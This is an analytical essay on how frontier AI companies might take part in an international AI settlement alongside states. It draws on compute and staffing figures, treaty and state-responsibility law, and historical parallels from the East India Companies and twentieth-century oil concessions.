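# Frontier AI companies as parties to an international settlement alongside states

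## What a settlement is, who can sign one, and what AI companies control

A settlement is a lasting agreement on who controls very powerful AI, what nobody may do with it, and how countries share the gains and the authority it brings. Governments may need one after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. They would have to decide whether to cap the capability of the largest systems, and who may train and run them. They would need inspectors or another way to catch cheating. They would also have to divide income that might be concentrated in one or two countries, and agree on who amends the rules when advances in the technology make them outdated.

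Arms control is the obvious model for a settlement, but it fits badly in one respect because the leading AI systems belong to companies, while the governments that signed nuclear treaties owned the warheads. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, describe these systems as "private artifacts" that their makers design to earn a return. A frontier AI company trains the most capable models or controls what such training needs. A government that promises to limit training is making a promise about how these companies will behave. To keep it, the government has to know what they have built and be able to stop them. If it also wants the benefits of the technology, it has to get them to keep working.

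### Models, computing power and staff

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both companies are based in San Francisco.

Possessing a model means possessing its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A company can keep that file and sell only access to the model, or it can publish the file, after which anyone can run a copy. Published models are less capable than the leading ones, but they are no longer harmless. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which a published model, GLM 5.3, used published security fixes to work out how to attack browsers that had not yet received them. It broke into six recent versions of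 Firefox without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Governments can bargain with the few companies that hold the leading unpublished models, but they have nobody to bargain with over copies already in circulation.

Computing power is easier to count because it consists of chips in buildings. Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. The usage estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the column on owners also draws on its *AI Chip Owners*.

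| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
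| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have led. The last column matters more for a settlement because it shows that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. A government that wanted to cut off either company could therefore go to that company's suppliers.

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft holds just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle a little over 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that these five owners together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Google's share implies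 a world total of some 20 million H100 equivalents, of which the five developers in the table were using about 30%. The rest went to advertising systems, cloud customers and other uses, so a cap on frontier training would leave a large reserve of chips that somebody could switch to such training.

All these figures describe the end of 2025 and go out of date quickly. OpenAI's data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts the company's commitments for future computing at roughly $800 billion. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic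 to control most of the world's available AI computing power by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He reasons that the two will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt, so half of the additions would provide more computing power than everything already installed. The "control" he forecasts could still mean renting the computing power rather than owning it.

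Concentration is greater further up the supply chain. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, puts Nvidia's share of the market for data center GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, at 92%, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking at 65%. The Nvidia figure overstates the company's share of all AI chips, because it excludes Google's own chips, which are not GPUs and make up most of the AI chips Google owns.

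Staff are the hardest of the three to measure. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which drew on the company's registration for a stock market listing. That count includes salespeople and lawyers, so far fewer must be able to run a frontier training project from start to finish. The company spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, a good part of it in stock. A government cannot seize know-how the way it can seize a data center, because people can resign, emigrate or work badly. A state that took over a laboratory but lost its researchers might struggle to improve the model it had acquired.

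### Bremmer's claim and the statist reply

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Technopolar Moment", that holdings like these make a company something like a state. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes his claim that the largest technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. They build that space, write its rules and decide who may enter. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, where he summarized the essay, Bremmer pointed to the days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without any government telling them to, Facebook and Twitter shut out President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Bremmer granted that older corporate giants such as the East India Company had also shaped policy, but said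 they worked in physical space and through governments.

Statists reply that digital space depends on physical space. Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, made this argument almost at once. In the extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), Walt observes that companies owe limited liability and legal personhood to governments, and that the Chinese firm Huawei suddenly could not buy chips because a government had blocked the sales. Drezner, in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, reversed an old Marxist phrase to describe the "structural dependence of capital on the state". As evidence, Drezner cited how the supposedly sovereign companies and their owners had fared against governments. China had prevented the sale of TikTok to an American buyer. The United States had restricted chip exports to China although this hurt Apple and Intel.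 Elon Musk, having bought Twitter, was taking care not to offend any government whose goodwill he needed.

Bremmer had already conceded much of this when he acknowledged that servers, data centers, money and people are all in territory that some state controls. The concession matters more for AI than it did for social media. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million American homes, and nobody can hide a load of that size or run it without power lines or generating plants that a public authority has to permit. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it relies on courts to enforce its contracts. Another of Walt's arguments applies less well to AI. The investor Matt Clifford quotes a line from Walt's reply, "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional." That was true of Facebook, but a country could hardly do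 without AI once its economy and army depended on it.

The statist case also has a gap that matters a good deal for a settlement, because it shows that some state can compel each company but not that states in general can. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has been installed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, so two governments have most of the machines within reach of their police. France and India are in a quite different position. Srivastava and Bullock quote a French government commission that wrote in 2024 that the country's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty" and leaves it dependent on others. Such countries may see an American company and the American government as a single counterpart, or as two that could each let them down.

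Bremmer's 2025 revision moved in this direction. Its *Foreign Affairs* version was subtitled "The Frightening Fusion of Tech Power and State Power". His summary, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, repeats the claim that companies make decisions of state. Its example is Musk, whose satellite network Starlink kept Ukraine online in 2022. Musk later refused to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack, and the Pentagon could not reverse his decision. But Bremmer now sees states regaining power through export bans and industrial policy, and some technology leaders trying to capture the American state instead of escaping it. In his account, this results in two poles, a United States where a few companies sway public policy and a China where companies serve the Communist Party.

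Weymouth reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, in which states respond to the companies' control of chips, computing and models by forming "techno-blocs". These are selective alliances that bring the firms into the governing arrangement in exchange for markets, energy and capital. If either author is right, the companies will be close to the negotiations even if the law gives them no formal role. Bremmer concludes that governance may have to include them, as GZERO Media's *What is a technopolar world?* notes. But if the companies and the United States government are fused, other governments will want to know whose interests the American delegation represents.

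### Who can make a treaty

This power does not give a company the capacity to sign a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 code on how states make, interpret and end their agreements, defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". Under Article 6, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties, but the Convention has no corresponding article for companies.

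The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only agreements between states, but under Article 3 this limit does not affect the legal force of agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", meaning those that hold rights and duties directly under that law. Whether those agreements are binding depends on other rules. When several states and another subject sign the same agreement, the Convention still governs the states' relations with one another. So if the United States, China and an AI company signed one document, the company's signature would not by itself invalidate the promises between the two governments. The signature's effect for the company is less clear, and depends on whether a company can be a subject of international law at all.

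The drafters were thinking mainly of international organizations, but also of others such as the Holy See and insurgent groups. The International Court of Justice had held in 1949 that the United Nations has international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law, because its members had given it functions that it could not perform otherwise. A second Vienna convention, of 1986, applies the rules on treaties to agreements that international organizations make with states or with each other. It covers only intergovernmental organizations, and each organization's capacity to make treaties depends on its own rules. After more than three decades the convention still lacked the 35 state ratifications it needs to enter into force, though international organizations routinely sign treaties without it.

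A company does not qualify under either convention, but it can hold particular rights at the international level. Under a 1965 convention on investment disputes, for instance, a foreign investor can take a government to arbitration if that government has consented. The states that granted this right can withdraw it, and it does not include the power to make treaties. Srivastava and Bullock borrow the term "sovereignty cartel" for the habit behind these rules, which is that states reserve sovereign powers for themselves. Even a technology firm richer than most states cannot join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty.

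The bar on companies becoming parties is very firm in practice but less firm in law than it looks. States make international law by consent, so if they wanted to, they could write an agreement that gives a named company rights and duties.

### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

If only governments sign, the agreement applies to companies through them, which raises the question of when a government is responsible for a company's actions. A company's home state is the state whose law governs it and which can most readily compel it. If states agree to ban a certain kind of training run and a company carries one out anyway, has its home state broken the agreement?

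The answer depends on attribution, the rules that decide when a private actor's conduct counts in law as the conduct of a state. The standard statement of these rules is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries and armies, but not for that of private persons, with some exceptions. Article 5 covers a company that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm running a prison, when it acts in that role. Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

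Article 8 would matter most for AI, and courts have read it narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that although the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, the rebels' abuses were not American acts. They would have been only if the United States had had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a government could be an AI company's largest customer, provide it with land and electricity, and still not be responsible for a training run it had not directed.

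States still owe a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that private actors under their authority do not harm other states. The duty concerns effort, so harm alone does not prove a breach. The International Court of Justice applied it in 2010 to a private pulp mill on the Uruguayan bank of a river shared with Argentina. Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult properly, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of the duty to prevent pollution.

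Applied to AI, this leaves a large gap. A government could pass a law, fund an inspectorate, and still be deceived by a company that builds a forbidden model. The government would have broken no obligation, so the other parties would have a grievance but no remedy. States can close this gap because Article 55 lets a special rule for one field override the general ones. A settlement could make each government answerable for everything its companies do, but governments that doubt they can control their companies have reason to refuse.

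### Five positions for a company

A company can hold any of five positions in a settlement. From strongest to weakest, it can be a party to the treaty, a partner in a contract with states or an international body, a voting member of an institution, a consulted expert, or a regulated subject with no seat. Its position depends on whether the arrangement binds it directly and whether it can invoke the terms against a government.

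A party owes duties to every other party and can complain when one of them defaults. Since a party normally consents to changes in its own obligations, it may also be able to block amendments. Treaty law presumes that a head of state or foreign minister can bind a country, but who can bind a company depends on its charter, and the arrangements can be complicated. Under the structure in Anthropic's listing documents, an independent trust elects most of the directors, while a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder business. The home state's legislature or courts could change such arrangements or dissolve the company, and the other parties would have no say.

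The contract partner is also bound and can sue, but only over its own contract. For example, an AI company might lease computing power to an international laboratory under a contract that sends disputes to arbitration. If the laboratory's member states then changed the rules of the settlement, the company could claim compensation but probably nothing more. It would have little standing to object to what the states did to one another.

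Voting membership is different because it gives a say in decisions without necessarily creating any duty. The International Labour Organization has worked this way since 1919. Each country sends four delegates (two for the government, one for employers and one for workers), who vote separately on new labor conventions, but only states can ratify those conventions. Employers vote through their associations, and no single company has a right to a seat. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, an institution might seat them individually, and each company's vote would then count for much more.

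Consulted experts can speak but not vote. For example, companies take part in the technical study groups of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, but governments decide on its treaties. An expert's influence depends on who else understands the subject. If only employees of the companies being tested can judge whether a safety test works, their advice comes close to deciding the matter.

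As a regulated subject, a company has duties under a settlement but no seat among the parties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, but each government must pass the laws that require plants to admit them. A plant owner takes any complaint to that government.

The scale ranks legal standing, but a company with little standing can still have a lot of influence. As a regulated subject, Nvidia would hold no seat, yet negotiators might consult its production plans when drafting every clause on chips. A company can also hold more than one position. For example, an inspection agency without its own computers might have to rent them from one of the companies it inspects.

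## Chartered trading companies, 1600–1858

States have at times shared the powers of war and diplomacy with companies. In the seventeenth century the Dutch and English East India Companies, which were owned by investors seeking a profit, fought wars in Asia and signed agreements with its rulers. They did so lawfully, because each had a charter, the document by which a government created a company and fixed its privileges. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, trace the arrangement to the weakness of European governments, which could not project much force across an ocean and often could not raise money for ventures that took years to yield a return. Merchants could do both, and rulers gave them a monopoly of the trade in return.

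### What the charters allowed

The Dutch company began in 1602, when the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, merged rival firms that merchants in several towns had founded to trade with the East Indies. The States General also barred all other Dutch ships from sailing east of the Cape of Good Hope for 21 years. Under the charter, translated in Reynders and Gerritsen's *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (2009), the company could make contracts with princes in the name of the States General, build forts, keep troops, and appoint governors and judges. *The Rise of the Company-State* credits it with an explicit power to wage war, but the translation has no clause in those words. The company hardly needed one, since it had soldiers and could keep a share of any enemy ship it captured after an attack.

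The Dutch company's officers freely acted in the state's name. World History Commons reproduces a contract with island leaders in which a Dutch fleet commander acted for both the States General and the company's directors. In such contracts, the company usually offered protection, and the islanders promised to sell it their spice harvest at a fixed price.

The Dutch East India Company owed the state rather little in return for its charter. Its governors and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company. The company had to submit its appointments for approval, and its fleet commanders had to hand in a written report of each voyage. The charter also cost 25,000 guilders, which the state left in the company as an investment, while private subscribers put in about 6.4 million. The state could not use the company's ships or guns without its consent.

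Elizabeth I gave the English company less power. Her charter of 1600 granted a monopoly for 15 years, and the Crown could revoke it on two years' notice if it harmed the state, according to *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements*. The charter included no right to make war, but in 1661 Charles II allowed the company to build forts, send out warships, and make peace or war with any non-Christian ruler in its area. He also let its governors try people under their authority by English law. The king kept the power to make war on the Dutch or the Portuguese. The Crown collected customs on the company's imports and could still end the charter.

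### The treaty of 1619

The English and Dutch East India companies were seizing each other's ships over cloves, nutmeg and mace, which came from a few islands in what is now eastern Indonesia. Talks in 1613 and 1615 had settled nothing. The governments tried again in 1619, more because of events in Europe than because of the spice trade, as Ruoss (2017) explains in *Competitive Collaboration*. The Dutch truce with Spain was due to expire in 1621, and James I of England wanted a closer alliance with the Dutch as the Thirty Years' War began.

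Both delegations in London included men from the trading companies. King James sent privy councillors and Exchequer officials alongside leading merchants of the English company. On the Dutch side, several company directors also held public office as burgomasters or admiralty administrators, so it is hard to say which interest they represented.

The treaty, concluded in July 1619, was to last 20 years. Each side forgave past injuries. The English company would receive a third of the cloves, nutmeg and mace, and the Dutch company two thirds. Each company would supply ten warships. A Council of Defence in Asia, with four members from each company, would direct the ships. If the council could not settle a dispute, it had to refer the matter to Europe.

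The negotiators could not agree on forts. The Dutch company held nearly all of them and the English company wanted its own, so they put the question off for two or three years. Sainsbury's *East Indies, China and Japan*, a Victorian summary of the English state papers, includes the English company's petition to the king. In it the company protested that the article on forts would eventually exclude it from the whole trade. James had approved the article, and it stayed in. Later in June the company appointed a private committee to give "due consideration" to the king's commissioners, who included the Chancellor of the Exchequer. The phrase probably meant a present. The letter writer John Chamberlain suspected that the Dutch had already been paying for influence.

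A ship brought the treaty to Bantam, in Java, on 27 March 1620, more than eight months after the signing. In the meantime the Dutch had captured four English ships off Sumatra, according to ibiblio's *The End of the Struggle*, an older and openly pro-English history. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the Dutch company's governor-general in Asia, was furious at the terms and wrote to his directors that they had given a third of the spices to people who had "not a grain of sand on the beach" in the islands concerned.

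Coen was largely right about the balance of strength, and he did not need to reject the treaty openly. The Council of Defence met at Batavia, his new headquarters on the site of modern Jakarta, where the English lived as Dutch tenants. The treaty let the English use a Dutch fort at Pulicat, in India, in return for rent, but the houses they got were outside its walls. Dutch ships missed rendezvous with the joint fleet or left port without telling their allies. Coen's directors had accepted the treaty, but they then funded the policy that undermined it. As Ruoss recounts, they backed his plan for an armed trading network and between 1620 and 1630 sent at least 23,700 men to Asia, more than half of them military personnel.

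The English broke the treaty too. They did not maintain their ten warships because they lacked the money, and two of their traders in India agreed not to tell the Dutch about privileges the English had just obtained. The partnership also led others to hold the English responsible for what the Dutch did. In 1622 Indian merchants complained to a Mughal revenue officer in Ahmedabad about a Dutch robbery of silver and wanted the English to pay, since the two companies "were joined as one". The English spent the following weeks finding witnesses to say that the companies traded separately.

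Both governments were soon negotiating again. Dutch ambassadors reached London in November 1621 and stayed for more than a year. James once listened to the ambassadors and the English merchants for a whole afternoon, then admitted that he could not reconcile them. Sainsbury's *Preface* to the next volume of state papers lists four unresolved questions about the future of the trade: the number of warships, the building of forts, where the council should sit, and who could put whom on trial. The king's commissioners warned him that his subjects' lives depended on settling these questions, but six weeks later they recommended leaving the questions to the merchants. Ruoss writes that the talks led to no formal agreement, but the state papers contain a treaty of January 1623. Its first article, as British History Online summarizes it, bound each company to observe the treaty of 1619.

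### Amboyna

Jurisdiction became important within weeks. *From Competition to Conspiracy* notes that the companies had made their traders on the clove island of Amboyna (now Ambon) share houses to build trust. In February 1623 a Japanese soldier in Dutch service asked a sentry how strong the castle guard was. The Dutch governor, Herman van Speult, had him tortured until he accused the English, then arrested all 18 Englishmen in the area. Most confessed to a plot to take the castle after being tortured with water and, in some cases, fire. Van Speult executed ten of them, along with a group of Japanese soldiers and the Portuguese overseer of the company's slaves.

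Dutch historians have generally accepted that there was a plot, while the English called the affair a massacre. The case rested on the confessions. A search of the English trading posts found no incriminating letter, and by the English account the house on Amboyna held three swords and two muskets, against a garrison of 200 Dutch soldiers. The English president at Batavia had already decided to close the post. *The End of the Struggle* reports that his letter ordering the withdrawal arrived while the prisoners were awaiting execution, and that van Speult read it.

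The English company argued that only the Council of Defence, or failing that the two governments, could judge such a case. The Dutch company's defenders answered that the castle belonged to the States General and that the English were tenants there, so that the plot was treason under Dutch law. The Dutch company had kept its trade out of the state's control, but its defence now relied on the state's sovereignty. News of the executions reached London on 29 May 1624, 15 months after they took place.

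The English company asked James to seize Dutch ships in the Channel. He was angry, but he needed the Dutch as allies against Spain, and in June he approved pay for 6,000 troops to help defend them. The company wanted the treaty formally dissolved, and the joint arrangement had ended in practice. The victims' heirs received compensation only in 1654, after the first Anglo-Dutch war.

Slow ships explain much of this failure. By the time either government learned of a breach, company officers had committed several more. But faster news would not have made James break with an ally over ten merchants or given the English warships. Each government could discipline only its own company, and the Dutch government had little reason to do so because Coen's methods were working. Ruoss finds that from the 1650s the companies developed rules for the trade by dealing directly with each other, and that statesmen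 increasingly deferred to them until that relationship collapsed in the 1680s.

### How Parliament took back control

The East India Company's privileges were a political issue in England long before it ruled an empire. In February 1693 the House of Commons asked William III to dissolve the company on three years' notice, as its charter allowed, according to a text in Linguistic DNA. The company survived, partly through bribery. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had spent nearly £90,000 in 1693 on gifts to men in power. Its opponents then obtained an Act of Parliament for a rival company, and the two merged in 1709, according to Reviews in History.

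In 1757 the company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, one of the richest provinces in Asia. British ministers at first took a share of the money rather than taking over the government of the province, and from 1767 the company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. Parliament took another 91 years to remove the company from power, in five main steps.

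| Act | What the company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Its privacy and some appointments. Directors had to show ministers their correspondence from India, Parliament named the first governor-general and his council, and the Crown appointed judges in Calcutta | Its trade monopoly and the government of its territories |
| 1784 | The final say on war, revenue and administration, which passed to a Board of Control appointed by the Crown | Its monopoly and most appointments |
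| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The monopolies of tea and of trade with China, and the administration of India |
| 1833 | All its remaining trade | The administration of India, in trust for the Crown |
| 1858 | Its territories, its army and the government of India | A legal existence, mainly to pay dividends, until 1874 |

Parliament increased its control over the company mostly when the company needed something. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a loan. The next year Parliament lent it £1.4 million, but also passed the first act and limited its dividends. In 1813 and 1833 the company's charter was about to expire, and it needed a new one to continue. By then merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other ports were also lobbying against it because they wanted the Asian trade for themselves.

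The company could still defeat a government that moved against it too quickly. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to transfer its powers to commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, George III let the House of Lords know that he would regard anyone who supported it as an enemy, and the Lords rejected it. The king then dismissed the ministry. William Pitt, the next prime minister, secured the company's agreement before passing a milder act in 1784. Shareholders also benefited from later reforms. From 1833 they received a fixed dividend of 10.5% a year, paid by Indian taxpayers.

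Legal control from London did not make company officials in India obey. The act of 1773 required the company's government in Bombay to get approval from Calcutta before starting a war or making a treaty, except in an emergency. In 1775 Bombay nevertheless signed a treaty with a claimant to power in the Maratha state and went to war for him. Calcutta disowned the treaty, but the fighting had already begun. In 1784 Parliament declared that conquest in India was repugnant to the nation's wishes. Governor-General Richard Wellesley nonetheless conquered large parts of India between 1798 and 1805, at first with encouragement from ministers.

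Parliament transferred the East India Company's government of India to the Crown only after the rebellion of 1857. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, a company official, drafted the company's petition against the transfer. The act of 1858 made the company's treaties binding on the Crown, so Indian rulers kept their agreements. The staff were harder to transfer. Many of the company's European soldiers objected that nobody had asked whether they wanted to serve the Crown, and about 10,000 took a discharge.

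### Whether the power was the company's own

The legal status of these companies came up again in the *Island of Palmas case* (1928), in which the Netherlands and the United States disputed a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The Dutch relied partly on contracts that their company had made with local rulers from 1677 onward. The arbitrator, Max Huber, held that the company's acts in occupying and colonizing the region "must, in international law, be entirely assimilated to acts of the Netherlands State itself".

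Huber's reason was that the state had given the company public powers. The 1648 peace treaty between Spain and the Netherlands had recognized this by covering peoples allied with the Dutch companies. The result resembles the modern rule of attribution for companies that exercise governmental authority, but Huber did not look for state instructions behind each act. A heading in the United Nations' edition of the award describes the company as a "subject of international law", which goes further than Huber did, since he treated the company as an arm of the state.

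Huber gave the local rulers less legal standing than the company. He held that their contracts with it were not treaties and could not create rights and obligations as treaties do, but that the law still had to take them into account because they showed who exercised power in a territory. He described them as a way of organizing a colony internally, with the ruler as vassal. The contract of 1677, for example, required the ruler to keep Spaniards out of his lands and to allow no religion except Dutch Protestantism. The Netherlands won the island. Under this doctrine, a trading company could bind a European state, but an Asian prince could not fully bind anyone. The difference had more to do with empire than with how the parties had behaved.

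In *The Company-State* (2011), the historian Philip Stern argues that the English East India Company was a political body in its own right long before it conquered Bengal. He would object to calling it an arm of the state. It taxed, judged and governed people, and its leaders thought hard about how to do so. Whites Writing Whiteness' *The company-state and sovereignty* quotes him refusing to call it "state-like" or "semi-sovereign", terms that measure it against a kind of state that did not yet exist. In seventeenth-century England, many corporations, such as towns and guilds, had powers of government, and the Crown was only the greatest of many authorities.

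Phillips and Sharman accept much of this, including the companies' autonomy, but put more weight on delegation. Rulers gave the companies specific powers because they could not use those powers themselves at such a distance. They argue that the companies declined when the costs of war and of governing large populations reduced profits, while European states became able to project force on their own.

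A government could recall powers it had lent to a company, but if the company held them in its own right, the government had to bargain for them or break the company. The British East India Company had powers of both kinds. Parliament never doubted that it could legislate for the company, and the Crown had the right to revoke its charter from the beginning. But the company's right to the revenues of Bengal came from the Mughal emperor, not from an English charter. In 1813 Parliament thought it necessary to declare that the Crown had "undoubted sovereignty" over the company's territories. Delegation explains the company's legal position better than its practical one. By 1765 it had acquired an army, a tax base and friends in Parliament that the Crown had never granted, and recalling the original powers was no longer enough to control it.

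### Differences from AI companies

The chartered companies differed most plainly from AI companies in having territory and armies. According to Phillips and Sharman, the Dutch company had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas in the seventeenth century, and the English company eventually ruled a fifth of the world's population. An AI company rules nobody and has no troops, so it could not keep the police out of its data centers by force. The historian Linda Colley, reviewing Phillips and Sharman's later book on the subject in the London Review of Books, compares company-states with the Chinese firm Huawei, which has investments in more than 170 countries. Huawei has the geographical reach of the old companies but no power to govern.

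Companies also can no longer cite slow communication, which was Coen's best excuse. A government can send an order to San Francisco in seconds and know by evening whether the company has switched off a model. It may still depend on the company's own staff to judge what a model can do, much as the directors in Amsterdam depended on Coen's letters. A government can reduce that dependence by hiring inspectors who understand the systems, an option nobody had in 1620, when the voyage took eight months.

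Unlike the East India Company, AI companies are ordinary corporations that did not need a grant of public power to start operating, so they have no charter to renew. The East India Company's charter ran out every 20 years, and Parliament used those expiry dates to take away its trade. A government that wants similar concessions from an AI company has to find another occasion, such as a permit application, a large public contract or a loan request.

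## Oil companies and concession agreements, 1901–1977

Twentieth-century oil companies needed permission from foreign governments to extract oil, which they obtained through concessions. A concession is a contract in which a state gives a company the right to exploit a resource for a set period on stated terms. Because the company is a party to the contract, it can in principle hold the government to those terms. Iran and the company now called BP tested that principle for half a century.

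### Iran and its concessionaire, 1901–1954

In May 1901 the ruler of Persia, now Iran, badly needed cash. He sold William Knox D'Arcy, an English investor, a 60-year exclusive right to look for oil everywhere except five northern provinces, which he left out to avoid offending Russia. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, D'Arcy promised £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares, and 16% of "annual net profits", which the contract defined only vaguely. D'Arcy had nearly run out of money by the time his drillers struck oil in 1908. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company took over the concession the next year. In 1914 the British government bought a majority of the company's shares to secure fuel for its navy. According to Petrini's *Public Interest, Private Profits* (2014), the government promised to stay out of the company's day-to-day business.

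The contract referred disputes to two arbitrators and an umpire, but Iran had difficulty getting the company to arbitrate. A list of Iranian grievances in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 82/34 II (F 94) APOC Concession* includes one about a small fixed payment of 2,000 tomans a year. By 1909 the arrears had reached 16,000 tomans. The company refused to pay and also refused the government's request for arbitration.

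In November 1932, after the Depression had cut its oil income, Iran canceled the concession. Britain took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations. The two governments agreed to let the company negotiate with Iran directly and to return to the Council if the talks failed. The company and Iran signed a new contract in April 1933. Iran got a payment per ton in place of the disputed profit share, but the contract ran for 60 years, ending 32 years later than D'Arcy's concession would have. It also barred Iran from changing the terms by legislation.

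That protection lasted 18 years. In 1949 the company, by then called Anglo-Iranian, offered Iran better financial terms than any other producer in the region had. But in late 1950 American companies agreed to split profits equally with Saudi Arabia, after the US Treasury let them deduct the payments from their taxes at home. The offer to Iran now looked poor by comparison. The Iranian parliament voted in March 1951 to nationalize the industry, and Muhammad Mossadeq, who had led the opposition to the offer, became prime minister.

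Iran now had the wells and a huge refinery at Abadan, but it could hardly sell any oil. The other big companies supplied Europe from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Anglo-Iranian advertised in newspapers that it would sue anyone who bought Iranian oil, and a British court in Aden ruled that one such cargo still belonged to the company. The US Senate's Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations said in *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* (1975) that a company with its own concessions was unlikely to buy oil from a nationalized one, because doing so would set a precedent against itself. According to the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, only the major companies had enough tankers to move Iran's oil in volume. Iran's oil industry stood almost idle for nearly three years. In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped Iranian officers overthrow Mossadeq.

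A consortium of companies took over Iran's oil production in 1954. Anglo-Iranian, soon renamed British Petroleum, held 40%, Shell 14% and the French company CFP 6%. Five American majors ended with 7% each. Smaller American companies, which had asked for 36%, shared the remaining 5%. An Exxon executive later agreed with a senator that the smaller companies' share had been window dressing.

The same five American majors were under investigation in Washington for running a worldwide cartel. The Justice Department described the cartel's arrangements as "in effect private treaties negotiated by private companies" and wanted criminal charges, but the State Department wanted to use the companies' tankers. President Truman ended the criminal inquiry in January 1953 and allowed only a civil suit. When the consortium talks began a year later, the companies told the American envoy that progress would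 suffer if the government pressed the suit. Within weeks the attorney general advised that the consortium would not in itself break antitrust law. The companies had little commercial need for Iranian oil, so the government had more to lose than they did if they refused to join.

### Whether a concession could be a treaty

While Iran's oil was off the market, Britain sued Iran at the International Court of Justice (*Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case*, 1952). The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. Iran had accepted its jurisdiction in a declaration ratified in September 1932, but the judges read the declaration as covering only disputes about treaties Iran accepted after ratification. Britain therefore needed a later treaty, and the concession of April 1933 would qualify if it counted as a treaty.

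Britain argued that the contract had a "double character". It was a concession between Iran and the company, but it had also ended a dispute between the British and Iranian governments that was before the League Council. The Council had received the text and declared the matter settled. Britain said that Iran had thereby made a tacit promise to Britain as well.

The Court disagreed. Britain had not signed the contract, which regulated only the dealings between Iran and the company and gave neither government a claim against the other. In going to the League, Britain had exercised diplomatic protection, the right of a state to take up a complaint on behalf of its national. Iran had promised Britain only that it would negotiate with the company, and had kept that promise. Filing the contract with the League's Council did not turn its terms into obligations between states.

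Britain also relied on Iran's treaties with other countries. Iran had promised Denmark in 1934 to treat Danes according to international law, and older treaties with Britain entitled Britons to most-favored-nation treatment. The Court held that Britain's claim rested on those older treaties, of 1857 and 1903, which were too early to give it jurisdiction. It found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, and the British judge, Arnold McNair, voted with the majority. The Court did not rule on whether the nationalization was lawful.

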